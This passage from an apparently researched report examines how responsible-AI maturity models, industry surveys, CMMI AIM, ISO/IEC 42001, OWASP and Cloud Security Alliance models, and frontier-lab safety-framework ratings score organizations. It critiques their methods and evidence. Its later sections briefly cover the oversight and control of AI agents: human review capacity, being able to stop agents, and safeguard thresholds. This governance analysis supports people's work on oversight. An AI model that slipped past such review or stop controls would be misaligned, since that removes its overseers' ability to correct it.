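Academics such as Krijger and Thuis (2023) also designed models, and researchers at Stanford and Accenture built one for a survey of 1,000 organizations, *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2024). GSMA (2024), the trade association of mobile phone operators, published a roadmap for its members that draws on work by the consultancy McKinsey. It has four levels (foundational, evolving, performing and advanced) and 20 sub-dimensions, and an operator's overall level is the mean of its levels on all 20. An operator can rate itself or hire an outsider, and the roadmap lists suitable evidence, such as a register of AI uses or a plan for handling incidents. To reach the lowest level, an operator needs published principles, defined roles, a register and basic criteria for choosing suppliers. It should then aim for a level that matches its ambitions, so a company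 that uses only bought-in tools for internal work can aim lower than one whose AI makes decisions about customers.

The Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit whose members include Amazon Web Services, comes closer to the CMM's idea of outside assessment. *Piloting a Maturity Model for Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Ferreira, Grilo and Maia, 2025) describes the Institute's 2022 assessment, which used workshops and interviews to give an organization a total score and one of five levels. In *Our Responsible AI Maturity Model*, the Institute has since renamed the levels aware, active, operational, systemic and transformative. At the top level, an organization measures its practices statistically, much as the CMM expected at levels 4 and 5. The Institute says organizations should treat assessments as tools for improvement, not judgements, but it also offers certifications, which customers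 are likely to read as judgements.

### A pilot in Portugal

Ferreira and colleagues are among the few to have tried a model on several organizations and published the results. They thought existing tools took too long, since the European Union's guidelines for trustworthy AI came with 133 questions. Their survey has 57 statements about 20 requirements. Nineteen people from three companies and two research centres said how far they agreed with each statement. Each organization was then rated as unaware, reactive, proactive or strategic on every requirement.

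They report that 44 per cent of the ratings were reactive and 33 per cent proactive, but the results they list for each organization come to about 49 and 28 per cent. The exact figures are therefore doubtful, though on either count most ratings fall in the middle of the scale. Only one organization, a translation company whose whole business depends on AI, reached the strategic level, and it did so on seven requirements. Risk management was among the weakest areas overall.

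The disagreements between colleagues are more informative. At a software company just starting with AI, one person rated the company unaware of all 20 requirements, while another agreed with most of the statements. At the translation company, the legal director strongly disagreed that the company told users when they were dealing with a machine, but most colleagues agreed that it did. The director counted only what the company had formally written down and controlled. Senior staff in at least two of the organizations were more optimistic than their juniors.

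Without an assessor to settle differences between respondents, the rating depends on who fills in the survey. At an industrial automation company, two of the four respondents skipped the questions on risk management and a third somewhat disagreed with all of them. The company was still rated reactive rather than unaware, so the fourth respondent must have been much more positive.

Seventeen of the 19 respondents found the resulting report very clear, and all five organizations said they would repeat the exercise. This suggests the model is a good way to start a discussion, but the pilot did not test whether the ratings were accurate. Large organizations face a further difficulty because their units may interpret the same principle differently. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025) describes such friction between central standards and local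 practice at a global company.

### One profile, three scores

Even if everyone agreed on the ratings, they would still need a rule for combining them. Suppose an assessor rates the payroll company's work on its AI assistant in six areas, each from 1 to 5, and gives the areas that bear most directly on harm more weight:

| Area | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 5 | 10% |
| Staff training | 4 | 10% |
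| Documentation | 4 | 10% |
| Privacy and security | 4 | 20% |
| Monitoring after release | 2 | 20% |
| Identifying risks | 1 | 30% |

When every area has its own five levels, the closest equivalent of the CMM's gating rule is to take the lowest rating. The three rules then give:

- **Gating rule:** 1
- **Plain average:** (5 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 2 + 1) / 6 = 3.3
- **Weighted average:** 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 2.8

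The company has excellent policies but almost no idea how its assistant could hurt anyone, yet either average rounds to a respectable level 3. Its weakness in identifying risks also makes its other ratings less valuable, because staff cannot monitor or document a danger that nobody has noticed.

A second company with ratings of 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4, in the same order, has the same plain average of 3.3, so a customer who sees only that average cannot tell the two apart. But the gating rule puts the second company at level 3, two levels above the first, and its weighted average of 3.5 is also higher.

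The plain average also rewards the easiest improvements. The payroll company can add 0.17 to its score by raising training from 4 to 5, the same as it would gain by raising risk identification from 1 to 2. With the weights, better risk identification is worth three times as much as better training. But a company that chooses its own weights can raise its score without changing how it works. If the payroll company gave policy 30 per cent, training and documentation 20 each, and the other three areas 10 each, its score would rise from 2.8 to 3.8.

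The more areas an average covers, the less a low score in one area affects it. Under GSMA's method, an operator at the top level on 19 sub-dimensions and the lowest on monitoring and incident response would average 3.85 out of 4 and presumably count as advanced. The four minimum requirements would not prevent this, because none of them concerns incidents.

The gating rule has the opposite fault. It would give the payroll company no credit for progress in other areas until its worst area improved. That is probably the safer mistake for a customer worried about serious harm. The six separate ratings are more useful than any of the totals, which is why Vorvoreanu and colleagues advise against an overall score.

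### What the models took from the CMM

| Model | What it kept | How it scores | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | Ordered stages and several of their names | No score | Whoever reads it |
| Microsoft | Five levels, with gating inside each dimension | A level for each dimension, but no total | The organization's leaders and teams |
| NIST-based | A five-point scale and written evidence | Averages by function or subject | Any evaluator, inside or outside |
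| GSMA | Ordered levels and lists of evidence | Mean of 20 ratings | The operator or an outsider it chooses |
| Responsible AI Institute | Five stages, with statistical measurement at the top | Total across five dimensions in the 2022 version | The organization, with the Institute's help |
| Portuguese pilot | Key practices for reaching the next level | Survey answers, combined for each requirement | Selected employees |

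Some of the CMM's less visible ideas also survived. Dotan and colleagues' robustness test covers money, training and senior managers, much like the supporting practices the CMM used to check whether a process would last. However, none of the models limits an organization's overall rating to that of its weakest area, or assigns different areas to different levels as the CMM did.

The most important feature of the CMM that the new models lack is the trained outside appraiser. The CMM's lead appraisers were never fully independent, but they had learned a common method and checked what companies actually did. Under the new models, the organization assesses itself or uses an outsider who has no common training in the model.

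Self-assessment is reasonable for self-improvement, since an honest discussion costs far less than an appraisal, but it is a poor basis for reassuring anyone else. In a 2021 survey, *Many Large Organizations Are Overestimating Their Responsible AI Maturity*, BCG judged that 55 per cent of organizations had rated their own programmes too highly. BCG sells advice to such organizations and had a commercial reason to find fault with them, but the optimism of senior staff in Portugal also suggests that organizations overrate themselves.

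## Surveys that score companies on responsible AI, 2024 to 2026

Surveys like BCG's have since grown larger, and several now score companies by industry and region. The most openly documented is *Responsible AI in the Global Context*, by Anka Reuel of Stanford and six colleagues, four of them from Accenture, a consultancy that advises companies on AI and helped pay for the work. In February and March 2024, an outside firm surveyed senior executives at 1,000 companies, each with yearly revenue of roughly $500 million or more. The paper lists 20 industries and 19 regions in its abstract but 19 industries and 20 countries in its methods section. The team concentrated on companies that had identified specific risks from AI or expected regulation within five years, which left out many that had given AI risk no thought and probably raised the scores.

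### Two scores for each company

Each company got two scores from 0 to 100. Organizational maturity covered management, such as how the company identified and monitored risks, whether leaders supported the work, and whether staff received training. Each question had five possible answers, worth 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points, and the score was the average across questions. Operational maturity covered safeguards on the AI systems, such as testing for bias or defending against attacks. Each safeguard earned 100 points if the executive said it was fully in operation and 0 otherwise, and the score was the average across safeguards.

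| Level | Score | Organizational maturity | Operational maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | 0 to 12.5 | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| 2. Assessing | 12.5 to 37.5 | 2.7% | 43.3% |
| 3. Determined | 37.5 to 62.5 | 25.0% | 40.6% |
| 4. Managed | 62.5 to 87.5 | 63.4% | 6.0% |
| 5. Optimized | 87.5 to 100 | 8.9% | 0.8% |

No company reached the top level on both scores. Reuel and colleagues conclude that execution lags behind planning, and that companies may look better prepared than they are.

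That may well be true, but using two different scoring rules exaggerates the gap. When asked how their companies identify risks, 48 per cent of executives said a structured approach was fully in operation, including 23 per cent who said it had its own resources. A further 43 per cent were still defining it or rolling it out. These answers average about 65 points on the graded scale, but would average 48 under the all-or-nothing rule used for safeguards. Six safeguards for the data used in AI averaged 46 under that rule, so the gap almost disappears in this comparison. Safeguards for reliability and accountability averaged only about 32 and 27, so some of the gap is probably real.

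Executives also answered questions only about the risks they had marked as relevant. A company that marks only privacy and has all six privacy safeguards in operation would score 100. A company that has the same six but also marks reliability, where it has two of six safeguards, would score 67 despite having more safeguards in total. In the survey, each additional risk a company recognized was associated with an operational score 0.65 points lower (p = 0.034). Reuel and colleagues suggest that many risks are harder to manage than a few, but the scoring rule could produce the same pattern.

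Accenture's *Responsible AI From Compliance To Confidence* places 1,000 surveyed companies on the consultancy's own four-stage scale. It reports that 8 per cent had principles, 78 per cent had a responsible AI programme, 14 per cent had put responsible AI into practice, and none was a "pioneer". The 78 per cent figure gives a better impression than the finding that more than half of companies are in the bottom two operational levels.

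The researchers repeated the survey in early 2025 with 1,500 companies. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, a yearly review by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that organizational maturity rose notably while operational maturity lagged behind.

### McKinsey's two editions

McKinsey has also run its survey twice. McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* covers the first edition, which more than 750 leaders in 38 countries answered in 2024. McKinsey rated their companies on four dimensions (strategy, risk management, data and technology, and operating model), divided into 21 subdimensions. The average score was 2.0 on a scale of 0 to 4. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a company at level 1 has developed basic practices, and at level 2 it is integrating them into its work. At level 3 it has all the necessary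 practices in place, and at level 4 it runs a comprehensive and proactive programme.

The newest edition, McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), surveyed about 500 organizations in December 2025 and January 2026. The average score rose to 2.3. Asia-Pacific went from 2.2 to 2.5, Europe from 2.0 to 2.3 and Latin America from 1.8 to 2.2, but North America rose only from 2.1 to 2.2. No respondents came from China. The share of companies with no responsible AI policies fell from 24 to 11 per cent. Only about 30 per cent reached level 3 in strategy, in governance or in controlling AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

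If companies typically differ by about one level, the standard error of the change in the average is about 0.06, so a rise of 0.3 is too large to come from chance differences in sampling. But the samples may have differed in other ways, and the scale changed. McKinsey added a fifth dimension for AI agents and now uses "governance" in place of "operating model". It may also have rescored the old answers. The first edition put US companies at 2.4, but the later figure for North America in the same year is 2.1, and Canadian companies would have to be both numerous and far behind to explain the difference.

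In both editions about 8 per cent of organizations reported an AI incident. Stanford HAI describes an increase in incidents because the share of these organizations with three to five rose from 30 to 50 per cent. The published percentages fit groups of 64 organizations in the first edition and 38 in the second, so apparently 19 had three to five incidents each time, while the number with one or two fell from 27 to 11. Since the second edition surveyed about a third fewer organizations, this is weak evidence that incidents became more frequent. The evidence that organizations lost confidence in their own response looks stronger, since 43 of the 64 rated it good or excellent in the first edition, compared with 16 of the 38 in the second.

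### What counts as an incident

Other surveys of similar size found far more problems. Infosys' *Responsible enterprise AI in the agentic era* (2025) covers 1,502 senior executives at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, and EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?* (October 2025) covers 975. Both firms sell AI services. The software company Box asked about one problem in its survey for *Control*.

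| Survey | What counted | Share reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | Harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment | 8% |
| Box | An AI tool showing someone content they should not see | 49% |
| Stanford and Accenture, 2025 | Each of five problems, such as a privacy violation or a biased model, over two years | 46 to 56% |
| Infosys | Any of eight problems over two years, including a lack of explainability | 95% |
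| EY | A financial loss from an AI-related risk | 99% |

A company that lost sales because its AI system gave a wrong forecast could answer "no" in McKinsey's survey and "yes" in EY's. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the same problem across the field, where inconsistent definitions make incidents hard to compare.

The counts also depend on whether anyone notices and records a problem. In the American Arbitration Association's *The AI Governance Gap*, only 33 per cent of organizations had a clear process for escalating AI failures, and 42 per cent handled them informally. A careful company that notices five of its six incidents in a year will report more than a careless one that notices three of its ten. This might help explain why 60 per cent of the most advanced companies in Box's survey reported an incident, against 46 per cent of those at an early stage, though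 the advanced companies presumably also use more AI.

### Companies grading themselves

Estimates of how many companies do well vary just as much. PwC (2025) surveyed 310 US business leaders, and 61 per cent put their organizations in the top two stages. Infosys counted fewer than 2 per cent of companies as leaders. PwC's respondents chose their own stage, whereas Infosys asked which practices a company used and calculated the rating itself. To count as a leader, a company also had to meet the standards on all four of Infosys's dimensions, which is close to the CMM's gating rule. The gap between 61 and 2 per cent is therefore probably due much more to the different methods than to differences between the companies.

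Executives may also be poor judges of their companies' safeguards. In EY's survey, companies reported adopting an average of seven out of ten responsible AI measures. But when EY asked the executives to match controls to five AI risks, only 12 per cent got all five right. Chief risk officers, whose job is to manage such risks, did no better, at 11 per cent. EY decided which answers were correct, and some may be debatable, but the result gives little reason to trust executives when they say the right controls are in place.

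Public documents provide a check that does not depend on executives' opinions. The AI Company Data Initiative's *Responsible AI in practice* examined what 2,972 companies disclose about AI and found that only 13 per cent aligned their AI strategy with a formal framework. In McKinsey's survey, 33 per cent said the NIST framework influenced their decisions. The samples differ, and being influenced by a framework is a lower standard than aligning a strategy with it. Companies also probably do more than they disclose, and probably overstate their practices when they rate themselves.

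### Whether higher scores go with less harm

The Infosys survey comes closest to connecting a score with losses. The companies it classed as leaders lost an average of $10,700 to incidents for each AI project, 39 per cent less than the $17,600 at companies in the next two groups. But there were only 25 leaders, and the comparison covers 1,029 of the 1,502 respondents. If leaders were as likely as others to be included, their average is based on about 17 companies. The next two groups had the same average loss, although one met about three-quarters of the standards and the other only a few. If better practices steadily reduced losses, their averages should have differed.

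Infosys also asked executives to rate the severity of the damage from 1 to 7. The averages were 3.9 for leaders, 4.0 for the next group and 4.7 for the one below, which fits a gradual benefit better. However, companies with responsible AI teams of more than 25 people had 16 per cent higher losses than those with smaller teams. Infosys's explanation is that these companies run more projects and are better at detecting problems. That is plausible, but by the same reasoning, a company with weak practices could report lower losses because it misses problems.

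In EY's survey, companies with defined principles had experienced 30 per cent fewer risks than those without. Companies that had lost more than $10 million had an average of 4.5 of ten correct controls in place, compared with 6.4 for those that had lost $1 million or less. These differences are in the expected direction, but the same executives reported both the controls and the losses.

The first edition of McKinsey's survey lists "fewer AI incidents (22 percent)" among the benefits of investing in responsible AI. This means that 22 per cent of respondents with policies reported a decrease, not that incidents fell by 22 per cent. In the newest edition, 25 per cent of respondents credited their policies with reducing incidents, although only 8 per cent had experienced any. Some companies may have gone from a few incidents to none, or respondents may have used a looser definition of an incident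 when describing the benefits.

McKinsey also found that companies investing $25 million or more in responsible AI had higher maturity scores and were more likely to report that AI added over 5 per cent to operating profit. It concluded that the investment is a "key enabler of sustained value creation". However, large companies can more easily afford it. Among those with at least $30 billion in revenue, 41 per cent expected to invest $25 million or more. Company size could explain both the spending and the higher maturity scores.

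PwC's evidence, reported in *Quantifying the value of Responsible AI*, is a simulation of two groups of hypothetical companies. Incidents fell by up to half in the group that spent an extra 10 per cent of its AI budget on responsible AI. PwC acknowledges that little data exists on how often AI incidents occur or what they cost, so this result must depend heavily on the firm's assumptions.

The academic study *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Attention and Firm Innovation* (Xiong, 2025) uses an outcome that does not come from companies' own answers. It analyses 2,452 earnings calls by large US companies from 2011 to 2021 and finds that managers' attention to responsible AI was associated with more innovation, as measured by patents. But managers can discuss responsible AI with investors without their companies practising it, and patents do not measure harm.

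No published study appears to compare companies' responsible AI scores with incidents, complaints or audit findings recorded outside the company. The evidence for these scores is therefore weaker than it was for the CMM, whose researchers at least had contractors' cost reports and logs of severe defects.

Public records could not easily fill the gap. The AI Incident Database, whose editors review reported cases, recorded 362 incidents worldwide in 2025. In McKinsey's newest survey, the 38 organizations with incidents chose ranges that add up to at least 128. The definitions differ, but the database evidently misses most incidents and over-represents those covered by the English-language press. Comparing companies' scores with its records might therefore mainly show which companies are well known.

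A useful study would also have to be large. Suppose good practices halve the share of companies that have an incident in a year, from 8 to 4 per cent. A researcher would need about 1,100 companies, more than twice McKinsey's latest sample, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Half of the companies would need to have good practices and half would not.

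### Companies that use AI and companies that build it

Most of the companies in these surveys are banks, retailers, manufacturers and other businesses that use AI. Frontier developers, which other organizations rate separately, are too few to affect an average across hundreds of companies.

In the first Stanford and Accenture survey, 88 per cent of executives thought that the companies developing foundation models (large general-purpose models) were responsible for reducing the risks of generative AI. In 2025, when executives had to choose whether developers or users were responsible, they split fairly evenly. The change in wording may explain much of the difference.

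The users also worry about different risks. In McKinsey's newest survey, 74 per cent of respondents considered inaccuracy a relevant risk, but only 12 per cent chose national security and 7 per cent physical safety. A retailer that forecasts sales with a bought-in model can reasonably leave those last two off its list of risks and still earn a high score, though it would be unreasonable for a company to omit them if it is training a model that might help someone build a weapon.

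## Maturity models for AI from standards and industry bodies, 2025 and 2026

Most of these surveys relied on executives' accounts of their own companies, without site visits to check them. The CMMI Institute, which took over the CMM family of models from the SEI, trains appraisers who make such visits. In summer 2026 it launched CMMI Artificial Intelligence Maturity (CMMI AIM), which applies its existing model and appraisal method to AI.

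### How CMMI AIM works

The Institute added guidance on AI to many of CMMI's existing practices rather than writing a separate model. According to the CMMI Institute's *CMMI AIM* (2026), all 31 practice areas now have some AI content, and 126 of the 276 practices, or 46 per cent, have specific additions. The payroll company's practice of tracking incidents, for example, might now extend to wrong answers from its AI assistant. A company that already uses CMMI can therefore adopt AIM fairly easily. But the practice areas were drawn up for other kinds of work, so any risk specific to AI has to fit under an existing one.

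The CMMI Institute also describes three usage scenarios that help a company decide which guidance applies. In the first, people use AI to help make decisions. In the second, AI does the work under human oversight, and in the third it works independently. The payroll assistant would fit the first scenario if it drafted replies for staff to edit, and the third if it corrected people's pay without anyone's approval.

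AIM uses CMMI's eight domains, but ISACA requires an AI appraisal to cover only Data, Security, and at least one of Development and Services. People, Suppliers, Virtual and Safety are optional. A company can therefore reach the top level of AIM without an appraiser examining Safety, the domain most directly concerned with harm. The Institute's description of Safety includes harm to society as well as faults in a particular product. Some dangers would still come up under Security and Data. The FDA could leave risk management out of its pilot because it reviewed risk management itself, but many companies that use AI have no such regulator.

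Appraisers judge each practice on the usual artifacts and affirmations, and rate it as fully, largely or partially met, or not met, on the scale explained in Ask the CMMI Appraiser's *What do the "Characterizations" in a CMMI Appraisal Mean?* (2025). Only certified CMMI lead appraisers can lead an AIM appraisal, after taking a one-day course and passing an exam. The CMMI Institute's *CMMI AIM Lead Appraiser Training* also requires six months' experience of adopting AI, including knowledge of basic terminology and the ability to tell supervised from unsupervised learning. An appraiser with this background can probably find out whether a company runs the tests it claims to run, but would need much deeper knowledge to judge whether those tests would catch a serious fault.

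### The pilots and the first level 5

Before the launch, appraisers tried AIM on IBM Consulting, Infosys and Government Technical Services Corporation (GTSC). ISACA says the participants helped to validate that appraisers can apply AIM reliably and consistently across diverse industries. Three evaluations, all of technology services firms, are very little evidence for this, and ISACA gives no figures on agreement between appraisers like those from the SPICE trials.

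GTSC's experience shows how an appraisal can help a company that wants to improve. In ISACA's *Case Study*, the firm says its teams were already using AI effectively but mostly in isolation, with inconsistent approval of tools and nobody clearly in charge. After the appraisal, it appointed a chief AI officer, issued its first company-wide AI security policy and added AI to its internal quality audits. It advises others to read the findings as "risk ratings, not grades", because the appraisers deliberately flag anything in doubt.

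The firm's evidence of results is weaker. One group used AI to finish a job in about a month, after estimating that it would take three to four months without AI. That suggests AI saved time, but the appraisal may not have contributed, because GTSC lists the same group among those whose existing practices it wants to copy.

In November 2026, Infosys became the first organization to reach level 5 (Lagonsin, 2026, *Infosys first to reach CMMI AI maturity level 5*). The appraisal covered its use of AI in software engineering and service delivery, and sampled more than 1,000 projects, compared with four in a typical CMM assessment around 2001. Even if only one project in 100 ignored the official process, a random sample of 1,000 would almost certainly include some that did. But Lagonsin does not report who chose the projects or how closely the appraisers looked at each one.

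The people involved were not very independent of the model:

- **IBM Consulting** was the founding sponsor of the working group that wrote the AI content, and one of the three organizations in the pilot.
- **Infosys** says that it contributed to both the content and the assessment method.
- **Benchmarked**, the firm that rated Infosys at level 5, had helped with the pilot, and the CMMI Institute's *Acknowledgements* list one of its directors as a member of the working group.

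The first company rated at the top level had helped to develop AIM, and so had its examiner. This is partly unavoidable with a new model, because few other people know it well, and it does not mean the rating is wrong. But a customer would have more reason to trust a level 5 rating from a firm that had no part in developing AIM.

It is also unclear what a customer can infer about harm from a level 5 appraisal. Infosys said the appraisal confirmed statistically validated gains, including higher productivity, faster releases and lower costs. Lagonsin's report mentions responsible AI governance and risk management but gives no results for errors or harm to users.

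Statistical control can miss such harm even when the figures are sound. Suppose the payroll assistant answers 1,000 questions a week and usually gets 4 per cent of them wrong, which puts the control limits at about 2.1 and 5.9 per cent. The supplier then replaces the underlying model, and the error rate falls to 3 per cent, which is within the limits. If the new errors include telling people they owe tax they do not owe, the assistant may now be doing more harm than before, despite making fewer errors. The company would find this out only if it also recorded how serious each error was.

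In June 2026 the SEI released its own AI Adoption Maturity Model, developed with Accenture and described in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU’s Software Engineering Institute and Accenture Release New Framework To Help Organizations*. The developers surveyed nearly 600 practitioners and reviewed more than 100 existing AI maturity efforts, many of which they thought lacked measurable criteria and consistent definitions. The model's five levels are exploratory, implemented, aligned, scaled and future-ready. Only one of its eight dimensions concerns risk and governance, and its main aim is to help organizations get a return on their AI spending.

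### ISO/IEC 42001 and the frontier developers

Anthropic and OpenAI advertise compliance with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, rather than a maturity level. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organization directs its work on AI. An outside body audits the system and decides whether to certify it. Certification has no levels, so a company that barely meets the requirements gets the same certificate as one that far exceeds them.

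Anthropic (2025) announced its certification in January 2025 and described it as independent validation that it has a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. OpenAI lists the standard among its accreditations and says its management system covers its consumer and business AI products and models. Microsoft (2025) reported a narrower certificate that covered only Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Business Chat. Customers therefore need to check what a certificate covers as well as who holds it, just as buyers once had to ask which part of an outsourcing firm had earned its CMM level.

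The standard requires a company to assess its risks but lets the company set its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. One developer might release a model only if it estimated the chance of a disaster at less than one in a million, while another might accept one in a thousand. Both could be certified if they had a documented process and followed it. The certificate also can't help anyone choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, since both claim to have it. The Defense Department had the same problem with level 3 once most of its suppliers had reached it.

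A company can use AIM and ISO/IEC 42001 together. The Institute sells a document that maps CMMI practices to the requirements of that standard and three related ones, so that a company can prepare for an appraisal and an audit at the same time.

### Three models from security specialists

Two security organizations have published AI maturity models that differ in what they score:

| Model | What it scores | Scale | Evidence |
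|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP AI Maturity Assessment (AIMA), August 2025 | An organization's practices across the life of its AI systems, in eight domains | Three levels | A short questionnaire or a detailed audit |
| OWASP Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model, June 2026 | Whether governance is adequate for each use of AI agents | Six types of deployment, set against four levels of governance | The organization's own judgement of both |
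| Cloud Security Alliance AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM), May 2026 | The security programme that protects the AI a company uses, in 12 categories | Five levels | Control objectives, with notes on suitable evidence |

AIMA adapts SAMM, OWASP's earlier model for software security, and adds domains for responsible AI, privacy and data management. The security company Tripwire considers it lighter and more technical than ISO/IEC 42001. An AIMA level can be based on a questionnaire or an audit, and a level 2 from a questionnaire deserves much less trust. Tripwire also warns that tools for testing bias and explaining a model's outputs are often limited. A company might therefore earn credit for regular bias tests that miss most of the bias.

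OWASP's newer model has the more original design. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), an organization identifies its type of agent, from an assistant built into a supplier's product to an agent that writes and runs its own code, and compares that type with its level of governance. At level 1 it has pilot projects with no defined limits on what agents may do. At level 2 it has formal policies, and people approve high-impact decisions. At level 3 it monitors agents continuously and can stop them. A grid marks each combination green, yellow or red, and the organization should not operate in the red cells.

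The grid gives a company two ways to correct a mismatch. Suppose the payroll company has level 1 governance and an agent that can run code on its customer database. The company can improve its governance, or it can remove the agent's access to the database until its governance improves. Removing access might take an afternoon and could prevent serious harm, but the company would get no credit for it under the CMM's ladder because its maturity level would not rise.

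The deployment types can overlap. The first is "shadow AI", meaning tools that employees use without the organization's knowledge or approval. If an employee secretly used an agent that runs code, it would belong to two types, and the organization could not put it on the grid until someone discovered it.

*Introducing the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (Mogull, 2026) presents a model from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security guidance. The model describes how a company's whole security programme should develop to defend the AI it already uses, and does not measure any single AI project. Its structure and level definitions drew more than 600 comments in public review. The control objectives, which companies check themselves against and which matter most for the score, had not been through that review when the Alliance published the model.

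### Whether the activities fit the failures

In *The CASE Framework* (August 2026), Telukunta, Lilis and Baron make a more basic criticism of maturity models for AI agents. They argue that these models measure whether governance activities exist and how widely an organization has adopted them, but not whether the activities suit the way agents fail. They discuss a Microsoft model, among others, but do not mention AIM, OWASP or the Cloud Security Alliance.

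Telukunta and colleagues distinguish agents from ordinary automation. A conventional program follows steps that its designers can list in advance, so testing it before release reveals much of what it will do. An agent chooses its own steps, and its behaviour also depends on its memory and on other agents. Telukunta and colleagues therefore want different methods for single agents, groups of agents, people supervising agents, and large fleets. A safeguard that works on one agent may do nothing to stop an error spreading through 200 agents that share information.

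For human supervision they use a principle from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, the law of requisite variety. It holds that a controller needs at least as many different responses as there are different disturbances to deal with. Telukunta and colleagues turn this into a condition:

human variety × amplification ≥ variety of the agents' behaviour

Amplification is the help that people get from tools. As a rough illustration that counts actions instead of kinds of behaviour, suppose the payroll company's agents take 20,000 actions a day and two reviewers can each check 200 properly. If software selects the riskiest 2% of actions, the reviewers get 400 a day and can just keep up. If the company then doubles its number of agents, the reviewers get 800 and can properly check only half. An appraiser who asks whether people review high-risk actions would be told "yes" in both cases.

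GTSC describes a similar danger from its own work, which it calls the "AI handoff": everyone assumes that someone else has checked the output.

The criticism applies most strongly to ISO/IEC 42001, because a certificate mainly confirms that a management system exists and operates. It applies less to AIM, whose appraisers also examine measured results, though the results Infosys announced were mostly about speed and cost. OWASP's grid comes closest to meeting the criticism, because the governance it requires depends on the type of agent. But none of its six types, as Infosecurity Magazine lists them, is specifically for several agents working together.

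Telukunta and colleagues propose a rival maturity model, with an index that gives the weakest of the four areas more than half the weight. If the weakest area counted for 60 per cent and the plain average for 40 per cent, a company rated 5, 5, 4 and 1 would score 2.1, compared with a plain average of 3.75. This is a reasonable compromise between an average and the CMM's gating rule.

Their evidence for the model is less convincing. They report that 82 per cent of documented agent failures involved more than one of their four areas, but that figure depends on how they defined the areas and classified each failure. They also scored 35 deployments from public sources, and all 35 fell in the lowest band, possibly because companies don't publish the practices that would earn a higher score. Without deployments in other bands, nobody can yet check whether a higher score is associated with fewer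 failures.

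## Scoring frontier AI developers, 2024 to 2026

Several outside groups that grade frontier developers also rely mostly on public documents, because they have no right to inspect the companies. Their main evidence is the companies' safety frameworks. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed a way to grade these frameworks. At the time, only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the startup Magic had published one, and another 13 companies had promised to do so by February 2025.

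The rubric has seven criteria and 21 indicators:

| Category | Criterion | What graders judge | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Whether the framework, if followed, would keep risks acceptable | Causal pathways; empirical evidence; expert opinion |
| Effectiveness | Robustness | Whether it allows for uncertainty | Safety margins; redundancies; stress testing; revisions |
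| Adherence | Feasibility | How hard the commitments are to meet | Difficulty; competence; resources |
| Adherence | Compliance | How likely the company is to keep them | Ownership; incentives; monitoring; oversight |
| Adherence | Empowerment | Whether the staff responsible can do the job | Access to resources; autonomy |
| Assurance | Transparency | Whether outsiders can understand the commitments and the reasons for them | Clarity; comprehensiveness; rationales |
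| Assurance | External scrutiny | Whether third parties examine the framework | Expert review; implementation audits |

Graders give each criterion a letter from A to F. An A means that any further improvement would be marginal and that the company's effort clearly matches the stakes, while an F means that almost every part needs work. The criteria fall into three categories, which correspond closely to claims behind any maturity score: that the practices work, that the company follows them, and that outsiders can verify both. A high grade for feasibility may only mean that the company's commitments are easy to keep because they demand little.

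Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade, because a framework with an F for credibility and robustness would not deserve praise even if it had an A for everything else. For anyone who still wants one number, they suggest multiplying the scores for the three categories, each with its own weight. Multiplying penalizes a serious weakness more than averaging does. On a scale of 1 to 6, a framework that scores 1 for effectiveness and 6 for the other two categories has a higher average than one that scores 4 for all three (4.3 against 4), but a lower product (36 against 64). However, the weights in their formula don't affect how companies compare, because they multiply every company's result by the same amount. To make effectiveness count for more, a grader would have to raise its score to a power, for instance by squaring it.

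They illustrated the rubric with invented grades for five imaginary frameworks and left others to grade the real ones.

### SaferAI's maturity ratings

In October 2024, SaferAI, a French non-profit, published its first ratings of "risk management maturity", scoring six companies from 0 to 5. *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (Chow, 2024) reported that Anthropic came first with 2.2, which SaferAI called "moderate". OpenAI and Google DeepMind were "weak", Meta and Mistral were "very weak", and xAI scored 0 because it had published almost nothing about risk management.

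SaferAI explained its reasoning in *Towards quantitative AI risk management*, which criticizes developers for setting limits on dangerous abilities without stating how much risk they accept. In a typical argument it describes, one person thinks a model is too dangerous even with its planned safeguards because it could contribute to more than a million deaths, while another puts the chance of that at 5 per cent and finds it acceptable. No test of the model can settle their disagreement, which is about how much risk to accept. A company that wrote the second person's view into its policy would be accepting at least 50,000 expected deaths, and outsiders could then object.

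Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, and five colleagues set out a fuller framework in 2025, borrowing from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It has four parts:

- **Risk identification:** the company classifies known risks, searches for unknown ones, and works out step by step how each could lead to harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** it states the most risk it will accept and turns this into pairs of thresholds, one for danger and one for safeguards.
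- **Risk treatment:** it protects the model from theft, prevents misuse, looks for evidence that the model will not cause harm of its own accord, and keeps checking that these measures work.
- **Risk governance:** it settles who decides, who can challenge the decision, who audits the process, and what outsiders learn.

The paired thresholds work as an if-then rule. A company might decide that if a model can guide a novice through most of the steps of making a dangerous virus, its safeguards must stop more than 99 per cent of attempts to get round them. If they don't, the company pauses development or release until they do.

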